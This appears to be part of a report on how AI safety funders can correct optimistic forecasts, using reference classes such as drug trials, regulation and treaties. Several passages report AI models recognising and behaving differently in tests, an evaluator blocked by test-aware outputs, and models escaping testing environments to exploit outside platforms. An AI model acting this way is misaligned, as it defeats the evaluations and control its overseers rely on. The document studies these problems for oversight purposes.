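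| Step | Chance that this step succeeds | Chance that everything so far has succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The test detects the problem | 70% | 70% |
| The testers report it | 70% | 49% |
| The report changes a decision | 70% | 34% |
| The change comes in time | 70% | 24% |

A funder who knew only that the test catches 70% of dangerous models would overestimate its effect almost threefold. Even a perfect test would raise the overall chance only to 34%, because the other three steps would fail as often as before. A test that misses the problem can also do harm, since a company with a clean result may take less care.

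### Does the test detect the problem?

Models that recognise a test can make an evaluation misleading, just as they can make a safety technique look more effective than it is. Newer models are better at recognising tests. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Their main measure is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the same company's older ones.

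These scores measure how well models can identify a test when asked directly, in wording chosen to suit each model. They don't measure how often models consider the question unprompted, or what they do if they conclude they are in a test. The error could go in either direction, because a model might behave better in a test, or worse if it concludes that nothing in the simulation is real. A funder therefore can't convert a score of 0.89 into a correction factor.

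A model's awareness of being tested can stop an assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested. The evaluator was right to be cautious, but a funder who had paid for a verdict would not have got one.

*Safetywashing* (2024), a large review of safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), warned that many of them mostly track general capability. For example, a more knowledgeable model makes fewer factual mistakes, so its truthfulness score can rise without any safety work. A project that took credit for the rise would be claiming an improvement that would have happened anyway. Researchers can avoid this by testing the same model with and without the safety method. But the review notes that in research on how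 models cope with corrupted inputs, early work proposed measures that accounted for general capability, and later work gradually moved away from them.

### Do findings change decisions in time?

Outside testers usually need the developer's permission to examine a model before its release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that they also need the developer's goodwill to see the next model, which gives them a reason to soften their conclusions or leave things out. This is an argument about incentives, and nobody seems to have measured how often testers do this.

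Even when a company receives an evaluation's findings, it may not have to act on them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine AI companies, reports that xAI had no procedure linking worrying test results to decisions about releasing a model. It also reports that OpenAI's leadership could override the company's internal safety advisers.

Some findings have clearly changed decisions. In the first half of 2026, companies judged some models too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. The index describes Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks on them. A finding like that is hard to dispute because anyone can check that the attacks work. Evidence that a model might deceive people is usually more ambiguous, so it is probably less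 likely to change a decision.

Government intervention can come too late, whether or not it is justified. In June, Anthropic released its next model, Fable 5, with added safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds.

A model can also do harm before any decision about its release. The California governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. An evaluation designed to decide whether to release a model comes too late to prevent harm the model does during testing.

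No study has followed a large set of AI evaluations through all four steps, so the 70% figures are only an illustration. American city governments kept using only 27% of the nudges they had helped to test, which suggests caution about the third step.

### Have companies kept their promises?

Before governments passed laws on the most capable AI models, they relied on promises from companies. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to have outsiders test their models and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

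*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero in that area, so the other five averaged just over half.

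Some of these scores are probably too low, because the researchers gave no credit for anything a company kept private, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security. Some of the signatories also rarely develop models, so they have few weights to protect. But the scores are also too generous in that they count things a company would have done without making a promise. On these figures, an advocate who assumed full compliance would have overestimated it by a factor of about two, but nobody recorded such a forecast in advance.

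Companies made a second set of promises after a summit in Seoul in 2024. Twelve of them published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities each company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks with standard practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

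The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. A company that copied the strongest promise any competitor had made on each point would have scored 54%. In many frameworks, companies wrote only that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, which makes it hard to tell later whether they kept their word. These scores measure what the companies promised, and a company's conduct could be better or worse than its promises.

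Companies can also change their promises. Future of Life Institute reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. There is a reasonable argument for that condition, since a pause by one company achieves less if its rivals carry on. But a funder who treated the original pledge as firm would have overestimated its value. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its grades average expert opinions, so they are less precise than a score like 2.66 out of 4.3 suggests.

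In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions of companies' frameworks. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed one. The companies' own accounts of the revisions omitted 30% of the important changes and described another 34% only vaguely, for example by stating that a whole section had changed. Companies were more likely to omit changes that weakened commitments than changes that strengthened them.

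An AI model first classified the changes. Zhu then reviewed about a third of the entries individually, and no second person classified the changes independently. Some of the weaker versions may be improvements, if the original promise was impractical. The 75% is a share of the changes, so it doesn't mean companies weakened most of their commitments. In one revision of Anthropic's framework that Zhu examined in full, only five of 61 commitments changed in any important way.

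Forecasts need to account for the chance that a company later drops a safeguard it has adopted. If a company adopts a safeguard today and has a 20% chance of dropping it each year, the chance that it still has the safeguard after five years is 33%. By then, a claim that treats adoption as permanent would be about three times too high.

### What should the new AI laws achieve, and when?

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. Several laws could now provide one. Each rests on a forecast that its requirements will make companies behave more safely.

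| Law | What it should achieve | Timetable | Outcome data by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Better evidence about AI risks, and a way to check what companies say | In force since January 2026 | Incident reports are confidential, with annual summaries to follow |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks and fast incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 | None |
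| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent audits of developers | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | None |
| European Union, AI Act | Safer high-risk uses and better risk management for powerful models | In stages from February 2025 | Some data on documents, none on harm prevented |

The most modest forecast is for California's law. An analysis for the California Assembly called the law a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the law is meant to produce evidence that California can base later policies on.

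California is already considering much stronger rules. In September 2026, two years after vetoing a tougher bill, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November he published recommendations for state standards, compulsory outside testing and the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

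This could count as a success, because SB 53 was supposed to lead to better-informed rules, or as a failure, because transparency didn't prevent the incidents that prompted the new plans. The answer depends on whether the state learned about the incidents through the law or would have heard about them anyway. The public can't tell, because the reports are exempt from public records laws. According to *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a guide by the law firm Skadden, the state will publish only anonymous annual totals. Those totals will also be hard to interpret, because more reports could mean that models have become more dangerous, that companies run more of them, or that companies have become more honest.

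New York and Illinois followed California's approach. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits, but the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the first audits are not due until 2028. Until then, nobody will be able to test a forecast about whether audits make companies safer.

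It is also unclear how much these laws add to what companies would have done anyway. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice passed. Crediting SB 53 with the whole value of safety frameworks would mean counting documents that the large companies had already published. But companies were weakening those documents, so the right comparison is with the promises they would have kept without a law, and they might have kept few.

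SB 53 only partly prevents this weakening. A company can still revise its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Zhu argues that this is the wrong requirement, because a company can explain why it revised a document without listing which promises it changed. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less.

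The European Union's AI Act has the longest record, though still a short one. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that the Act's provisions began to apply in stages in February 2025. The rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that helps choose job applicants, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them to as late as December 2027. A forecast that assumed benefits starting in 2026 would need correcting for that delay alone.

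So far, researchers can mostly observe documentation. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, and found 1,394 English descriptions of models, datasets and applications that mentioned the AI Act. About 81% contained only short statements about who was responsible for complying, not how they complied. This is weak evidence of non-compliance, because a publisher can follow the Act without mentioning it.

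A voluntary code that accompanies the Act asks the largest developers to have independent experts evaluate their models. Most leading Western companies signed it, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not signed by January 2026. Meta also declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules. Advocates of a law seldom include such withdrawals in their forecasts, and it is unclear whether this one improved safety.

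Early signs suggest that the laws affect what companies write. Future of Life Institute reviewers found that five large developers published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked measurable limits, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. It is too early to say whether any of the four laws has reduced harm.

### Do treaties work?

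Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they would support a pause in AI development under certain conditions. Companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on terms others could verify. This would probably require something close to a treaty, and there is a long record of past treaties.

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and others published the first systematic review of studies measuring what treaties achieve. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. One of the researchers told Nautilus that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically, and that those 82 covered 53 treaties.

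Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, adds that some treaties may have done harm. For instance, studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour. This may be because repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them.

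Enforcement mechanisms, such as financial penalties and expulsion from a treaty's governing bodies, were the only design feature that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no apparent difference. This is discouraging for a proposed AI treaty that would rely on countries publishing information about their models. AI laws within a country are different because courts can already enforce them.

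The averages may not measure the treaties' effects accurately, because countries choose which treaties to sign, and those that sign may already have differed from the rest. The 53 treaties are a tiny share of the more than 250,000 that exist, and researchers may have studied the ones with the best data. A few treaties may also have worked very well even if studies can't distinguish the average effect from zero. Poirier and Hoffman say that researchers have studied some treaties too little to show a benefit.

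Studies found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from later stages, when the treaty became legally binding. If negotiations change how governments behave, an advocate who counted only the legal effects could underestimate what a campaign for a treaty achieves.

### Why do regulators overestimate costs?

Planners usually underestimate the cost of railways and dams, but regulators often overestimate what a new rule will cost the companies that have to follow it.

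Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts with later estimates for 25 rules on pollution and workplace safety, most of them American. They called a forecast accurate if it was within 25% of the later estimate, or if the later estimate fell within the forecast's range.

| | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
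| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Two American examples show how forecasters can miss cheap ways to comply with a rule. When the government considered a strict limit on a toxic chemical in cattle, it expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers found ways to reduce their cattle's exposure, and only three cows had to die. Before the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power plants, industry estimated that this would cost up to $1,500 a ton. Permits to emit a ton later sold for about $150, because smoke-cleaning equipment worked better than expected and engineers found that older boilers could burn much more low-sulphur coal.

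Forecasters seldom allow for such inventions. Regulators often have to show that companies can comply using existing methods. Some environmental laws also encourage regulators to estimate the highest plausible cost instead of the average.

The main difference from construction is probably who benefits from an error. An agency that wants a railway and a contractor that wants to build it both gain from a low estimate, and neither wants to publicise the overrun. A company facing a new rule gains from a high estimate, because it might persuade the regulator to weaken the rule. The company will complain about an estimate that is too low but has little reason to point out one that is too high. Harrington and colleagues support this explanation with programmes that are both regulation and public investment, such as the clean-up of toxic waste sites. The costs of these programmes tend to exceed the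 forecast, as they do in construction.

If new inventions make regulation cheaper, they should make railways cheaper too, yet railways rarely come in far below budget. Harrington and colleagues raise the same puzzle.

The evidence of bias is also weaker than it first appears. The two main American agencies in the sample did not consistently overestimate the cost per unit. They overestimated total costs mostly because they expected rules to remove more pollution than the rules did. Seven of the eight rules that used market incentives, such as tradable permits, cost less than forecast. Economists like to study such rules, so these rules make up a far larger share of the sample than of regulation as a whole.

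Later reviews have generally found that costs were overestimated more often than underestimated, and they often report an average ratio of forecast to actual cost above one. That average can mislead, because a forecast of twice the actual cost and a forecast of half the actual cost have an average ratio of 1.25, not 1.

For a funder of AI safety work, regulators' errors in forecasting how much pollution a rule will remove matter more than their errors in forecasting its cost. Suppose a $2 million campaign wins a rule that the regulator expects to cost AI companies $100 million and prevent 1,000 incidents. If only 60% of the companies obey, they spend $60 million and prevent 600 incidents. A reviewer would find that the regulator overestimated the total cost but got the cost per incident right. The campaign's cost doesn't fall with compliance, so its donors prevent 40% fewer incidents per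 dollar than they expected.

More recent reviews of benefits point in the same direction, though less strongly. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, the research group Resources for the Future looked at 22 environmental rules or requirements and found that regulators had overestimated the benefits of ten by at least 25%, underestimated those of six and been roughly right about the other six. Regulators' forecasts of benefits therefore lean towards optimism, but a funder who assumed that every rule would disappoint would often be wrong.

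Some benefits would also have come without the rule. Sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about two million tons for reasons unrelated to the new limits, mainly because railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport. Crediting the limits with the whole fall would be the same mistake as crediting an AI law with frameworks that companies had already published.

### What do experts expect safeguards to achieve?

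When a safeguard has no track record, forecasters can ask experts what it would do. For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with excellent records in forecasting contests to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, under various assumptions about AI.

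| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No particular assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most capable models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. According to the median estimates, these measures together would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added, or about two thirds of the total risk. An advocate could honestly quote either figure, so a reader needs to know whether it refers to the added risk or the total.

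Both figures assume that companies and governments adopt the safeguards, so they leave out much of the uncertainty in a funder's decision. If a campaign raised the chance that the whole package is adopted by 30 percentage points, the expected reduction would be about 0.26 percentage points instead of 0.85. A single developer could also undo much of the benefit by publishing the weights of a highly capable model, because anyone could then remove the model's protections.

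The experts were too optimistic about how much time was left before the danger arrived. Most expected AI to match the team of virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. This error doesn't show that they were wrong about the safeguards. Also, a model that does well on a written test may still be of little help to a beginner in a laboratory.

The research group Active Site randomly gave some people access to AI models and measured how well they carried out laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared the results with earlier predictions and found that superforecasters had been more accurate than specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an epidemic, and their estimates moved closer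 together.

Counting epidemics will provide almost no evidence about whether the forecast for safeguards was right. If safeguards cut the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, the chance of 50 years without such an epidemic is 82%. If they do nothing, the chance is still 53%. Fifty years without one would therefore be only about one and a half times as likely if the safeguards worked as if they did nothing.

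Researchers could learn more by testing the assumptions behind the forecast. They could send DNA manufacturers disguised orders for dangerous sequences and count how many they fill. They could also pay skilled attackers to look for jailbreaks, and repeat the laboratory trial using newer models with and without safeguards. If the manufacturers filled most of the orders, or beginners using a model with safeguards did as well as those using one without, the experts' forecast of a 90% reduction would almost certainly be too optimistic.

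## Which reference classes fit AI safety work?

The forecasting records described so far lead to very different corrections for the same project. The hypothetical code monitor is a software project, a piece of research, a tool that companies would have to adopt and a charitable grant. A reviewer could therefore correct its engineers' claim of 20 microdooms per million dollars in at least four ways.

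| If the monitor resembles | Past record | Corrected claim |
|---|---|---|
| Other software projects | Costs averaged 73% above budget | 11.6 |
| Published research findings | Effects were 40% as large when repeated | 8 |
| Nudges that American cities tested | Cities adopted 27%, not the 40% the engineers assume | 13.5 |
| Grants that GiveWell reviewed | Results averaged 1.03 times the forecast | 20.6 |

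Each row uses a different reference class, so a critic could cite the record of published findings and an advocate could cite GiveWell's, both with accurate numbers.

### Why the data cannot choose the class

Every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, as the logician John Venn noted in 1876. To estimate the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, will live to sixty-one, one could use records of Englishmen, of fifty-year-olds or of people with tuberculosis, and get a different answer from each. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this difficulty the reference class problem.

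Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a defect of frequentism, the theory that a probability is how often something happens within a class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek argues that the other main theories of probability have their own versions of the problem, including the theory that a probability is a personal degree of belief. An engineer can state a 30% chance of success as a personal judgement without a reference class, but probably needs one to defend that figure to a reviewer who says 5%.

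Even with excellent records, it can be unclear which reference class to use. In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, a white paper from the data company Citeline, Chancellor (2024) estimates that a drug entering human trials has a 6.7% chance of eventual approval. The figure is 19.1% for blood diseases and 4.7% for cancers. Leukaemia is a cancer of the blood, so a company with a new leukaemia drug could argue for either of these two figures.

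People can therefore choose the reference class that suits their conclusion. Forecasters call the resulting argument "reference class tennis". The same problem arose in the court case of Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian caught smuggling heroin into New York in 1991. His sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips. Prosecutors estimated that amount from what officers had found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport, and scholars have debated whether that was the right reference class.

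In 2009 the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed choosing reference classes with a statistical criterion that favours grouping past cases in ways that fit the data and penalises complicated groupings. A University of Kent blog post supports the idea because it would let people choose between classes consistently. But the criterion can only compare groupings of cases with the same kind of outcome. A court could use it to decide whether to group smugglers by airport or by nationality, but a funder could not use it to decide whether a code monitor is more like a railway or a cancer drug, whose outcomes differ in kind.

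*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case, but can reduce it for someone who makes many predictions at once. A funder with thousands of scored forecasts could check whether they were right on average for research grants, small grants and new organisations, without deciding which grouping mattered most. AI safety funders have far too few outcomes for that, so they have to choose their reference classes by argument.

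### Four tests for a class

The choice becomes less arbitrary if a funder settles on some tests before finding out how large a correction each class would give.

Projects in the reference class should produce their benefit by a similar causal route, which matters more than similar subject matter. The record of smoke alarms would be a better guide to the code monitor than the record of an AI program that writes advertisements, even though the program has more technology in common with the monitor. Like the monitor, a smoke alarm prevents harm only if it detects something rare, seldom raises false alarms and prompts somebody to act.

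To measure how far advocates overestimate their projects, we need a reference class in which their forecasts were recorded beforehand. Without those forecasts, we can learn only how often projects succeed. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined old forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found few lessons. Many were too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises had ever checked the results. Most arguments about long-range forecasting relied on anecdotes, with optimists and sceptics each listing the predictions that supported their view.

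The record also needs to show how far along the work was when each forecast was made. In 2004 consultants used past projects to check the budget for a tram line in Edinburgh, and calculated that £400 million had an 80% chance of being enough. They warned that this figure was probably too low, because the past forecasts dated from the decision to build and the tram project had not yet reached that stage. The line eventually cost £628 million in 2004 prices.

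The reference class should include failures. A drug company that publishes mainly its successes will appear to have a high success rate. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Treatment Success in Cancer*, their study of GlaxoSmithKline's cancer trials, only because the company had agreed to put all its trial results online to settle a lawsuit with the State of New York.

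Finally, a reference class needs enough cases. Suppose the ratio of outcome to forecast differs from the typical ratio by more than a factor of two in about a third of projects. A funder with five past projects would then know the typical ratio only to within a factor of about 1.8. Thirty projects would narrow this to 1.3, and a hundred to 1.15. GiveWell's lookbacks do well on the other tests, but there are too few of them.

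### How often do new drugs succeed?

Construction and social programmes are poor comparisons for technical safety research, where a team often doesn't know whether its idea can work at all. Drug development is a closer comparison because most of the ideas are new, the tests become more realistic and expensive at each stage, and many drugs that look promising in early tests fail later. Chancellor's figures cover 10,954 drug programmes between 2014 and 2023.

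| Stage | Chance of passing | Chance of approval for a drug starting this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I: first tests in people | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| Phase II: early tests of whether it works | 28.0% | 14% |
| Phase III: large trials | 55.0% | 50% |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 92% |

The engineers give their monitor a 30% chance of working. By this record, 30% is very optimistic for an untried idea but modest for a prototype that has already caught sabotage in realistic tests. A funder who applied the Phase III success rate to an untried idea would overestimate its chances more than sevenfold.

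Some drugs fail for reasons largely unrelated to whether they work. Chancellor names a lack of market potential as a leading cause. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) attributes 77% of failures to biological causes such as poor safety or effectiveness. Excluding the other 23% of failures would raise the overall success rate from 6.7% to only about 8.5%.

Filipova and colleagues found that 80% to 91% of drugs entering trials had failed since the 1960s, so low success rates are not new either. Some of these researchers belong to groups that oppose animal testing, which gives them an interest in showing that current methods fail, but Citeline's data point to a similar failure rate. Estimates vary by source. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2019) examined more than 21,000 compounds, and its results differed noticeably in several cases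 from widely quoted ones based on smaller industry databases. Citeline's own estimate of the success rate also fell from 10.4% in 2014 to 6.7% in 2024, though IQVIA (2026), another data company, reports that success rates are now holding steady.

These rates can replace an engineer's guess about the chance of success, but they can't measure optimism, because they don't include what the developers expected. A low rate also doesn't show that the money was wasted. Chancellor points out that companies could raise their success rates by developing only close copies of existing drugs.

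Approval doesn't guarantee wide use. According to *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval*, only 49% of 190 drugs approved between 2004 and 2011 ever appeared in a list of the top 3,000. However, some of the others treat rare diseases and could never have sold widely.

### What cancer researchers expected of their trials

Publicly funded cancer trials pass more of the tests. To decide how many patients they need, researchers have to state how large a benefit they expect. Djulbegovic and colleagues reviewed 77 late-stage trials by a Canadian network, including unpublished ones, and found a recorded expectation for 98% of the comparisons.

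The Canadian investigators judged the new treatment better in 44% of comparisons, although only 25% showed a statistically significant benefit. In the trials that the US National Cancer Institute's networks had completed since 1955, investigators preferred the new treatment 41% of the time. *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* reports similar results for publicly funded trials in Britain.

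Medical ethics helps keep these win rates near half. Doctors are supposed to assign patients at random only when nobody knows which treatment is better, so trials with an obvious winner are rare. No such rule prevents a funder from paying for a monitor that is clearly better than nothing, so the win rates may not apply to AI safety.

Success rates also depend on which outcomes researchers measure. GlaxoSmithKline's investigators judged the new treatment better in 80% of comparisons. But about three quarters of those comparisons tested drugs against nausea, and survival was the main outcome in only 6%, compared with 48% in the Canadian trials. When Djulbegovic and colleagues looked at survival alone, the average benefit was equally small in both sets of trials. A safety team could achieve a similarly high success rate by choosing outcomes that are easy to improve.

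The gap between expected and actual benefits is more useful to a funder than the win rate. *‘Optimism bias’ in contemporary national clinical trial network phase III trials* examined 130 American cancer trials published between 2007 and 2017. Only 9.8% found a benefit as large as the planners had projected, and 64.6% of the plans gave no reason for that projection.

The review compares hazard ratios, which measure how quickly patients in one group die or relapse relative to those in another. A hazard ratio of 0.70 means a 30% lower rate. In trials without a significant result, the observed hazard ratio was typically 1.32 times the expected one. If the planners had expected 0.70, they would have observed about 0.92, an 8% reduction instead of 30%. That is about a quarter of the expected benefit, even though the hazard ratio is only about a third higher than expected. In trials with a significant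 result, the observed hazard ratio was typically 1.07 times the expected one, which in this example would leave about five sixths of the expected benefit. Those trials probably look better partly because a lucky result is more likely to be significant.

Other branches of medicine have a similar record. *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* found that researchers had overestimated the effect in 80% of 50 clinical trials. The median overestimate was 59%, and the middle half ranged from 9% to 226%. Ethics review did little to help, as researchers revised their calculations for seven of the trials during review and only two of those revisions lowered the expected effect.

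However, these expectations may not be honest forecasts. *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials*, which found that four in five trials had overestimated the effect, argues that some overestimation is inevitable because researchers design a trial to show that a treatment is better, while ethics requires real doubt about whether it is. Researchers also have a financial reason to assume a large effect, since halving the expected effect quadruples the number of participants a trial needs. In the 50 trials, the median expected effect was 0.60 standard deviations and the median observed effect was 0.43. Planning for the smaller effect would have required almost twice as many people.

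This makes cancer trials a weaker guide to what researchers privately believe, but not necessarily to what they write in proposals. A safety team seeking a grant also has a reason to promise an effect large enough to justify the cost.

Researchers can also be wrong about the counterfactual. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcome in randomised trials* reports preliminary results from 45 childhood cancer trials. In 33 of them, patients given the comparison treatment did better than the planners had anticipated. The median difference across all the trials was five percentage points. Suppose planners expect 60% of children to survive with the old treatment and 70% with the new one. If the new treatment does as well as expected but 65% survive with the old one, the benefit is half what they expected.

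Counting only positive findings would undervalue this research. *Association of National Cancer Institute–Sponsored Clinical Trial Network Group Studies* linked nearly half of one network's late-stage trials to treatment guidelines or new drug approvals, although only 25% to 30% of such trials usually have positive findings. Negative findings can be useful too, because doctors need to know which treatments to avoid. Google DeepMind's finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler probes was probably useful in the same way, since it helped other teams decide what to work on.

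### Which classes survive the tests?

| Safety work | Candidate class | Similar causal route? | Forecasts recorded? | Failures included? | Enough cases? | Useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Publicly funded cancer trials | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Size of the benefit |
| Technical research | Drug development | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Chance that an idea works |
| Evaluations | Adoption of nudges by cities | Partly | Yes | Yes | Barely | Chance that findings change a decision |
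| Training of researchers | School tutoring | No | No | Partly | Yes | Nothing |
| Public communication | Government nudges | For immediate actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Immediate actions |
| Rules | Pollution and workplace safety rules | Partly | Yes | Partly | Barely | Amount of harm prevented |
| Treaties | Treaties in other fields | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Chance of any effect |
| Large facilities | Construction and IT projects | Yes, for costs | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Cost |

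Only three classes do reasonably well on every test, and each covers a limited part of a claim. Cancer trials are the best available comparison for the size of a technical benefit. Government nudges fit a campaign that asks people to email their representatives, but not a video that might lead somebody to change careers years later. Construction and IT projects fit the cost of a new computing centre for safety research, but not the value of that research.

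Cancer trials could still be too favourable a comparison. An AI model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better until the test ends, which a tumour cannot do. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a technique may no longer suit the latest ones by the time somebody has tested it properly. But AI experiments are cheap and fast, and a team can try a monitor hundreds of times before its final test.

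The record of city governments may also overstate how often AI companies will act on evaluations. A company that acts on a worrying test result may have to delay a product, whereas a city loses almost nothing by improving a letter. Most of the forecasters in the nudge studies were outside experts, and people whose jobs depended on a programme might have made larger errors.

Tutoring has little in common with training safety researchers except teaching. Its benefit appears in test scores within months, while a fellowship in AI safety is useful only if it changes what someone works on for years. Research fellowships in other fields would be a better comparison if somebody had recorded what their funders expected.

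Rules and treaties offer weaker support. Too many of the 25 rules in the study of regulators' forecasts used market incentives. The treaty studies can justify a low estimate of the chance that a treaty works, but they can't be used to calculate a correction factor because they don't record what campaigners expected.

### Does AI have no precedent?

Some people would reject the whole table because nothing like advanced AI has existed before. Their objection is strong for the size of the risk and the share of it that a project removes, the two terms in the working formula that have no records.

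The case is much weaker for the other terms. Teams have gone over budget before, promising techniques have failed, and organisations have ignored useful findings. Chancellor calls every drug programme unique, but still recommends estimating its chances from the most similar past programmes. A funder can likewise use one reference class for the monitor's cost, another for the chance that it works and a third for adoption.

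A novel project may need a larger correction. The British Treasury's starting uplift is 51% for non-standard buildings, about twice the 24% for standard ones. If an engineer argues that no past project resembles the monitor, that is a reason for the funder to trust the plan less.

Dividing a project into parts has its own risks. The record of whole projects includes surprises that don't belong to any one part, such as the break-up of OpenAI's Superalignment team. The parts can also depend on one another. Suppose a careful AI company accounts for a quarter of the risk and a careless one for the rest. If the careful company has an 80% chance of installing the monitor and the careless one has no chance, the average chance of adoption is 40%, just as the engineers claim. But the monitor would cover only 20% of the risk in expectation, so their estimate of the benefit would be double what it should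 be.

### What if forecasters underestimate AI?

Forecasts of AI progress seem to point in the opposite direction from all the other reference classes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

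| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI researchers: first solution of a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 | 2026 |

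Even enthusiasts have underestimated AI, but their forecasts were about what AI models can do, not how much harm a project prevents. A funder therefore still has reason to mark down what they say about AI safety. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Capabilities can advance quickly while organisations change slowly, and a monitor needs both a working technique and a company willing to install it.

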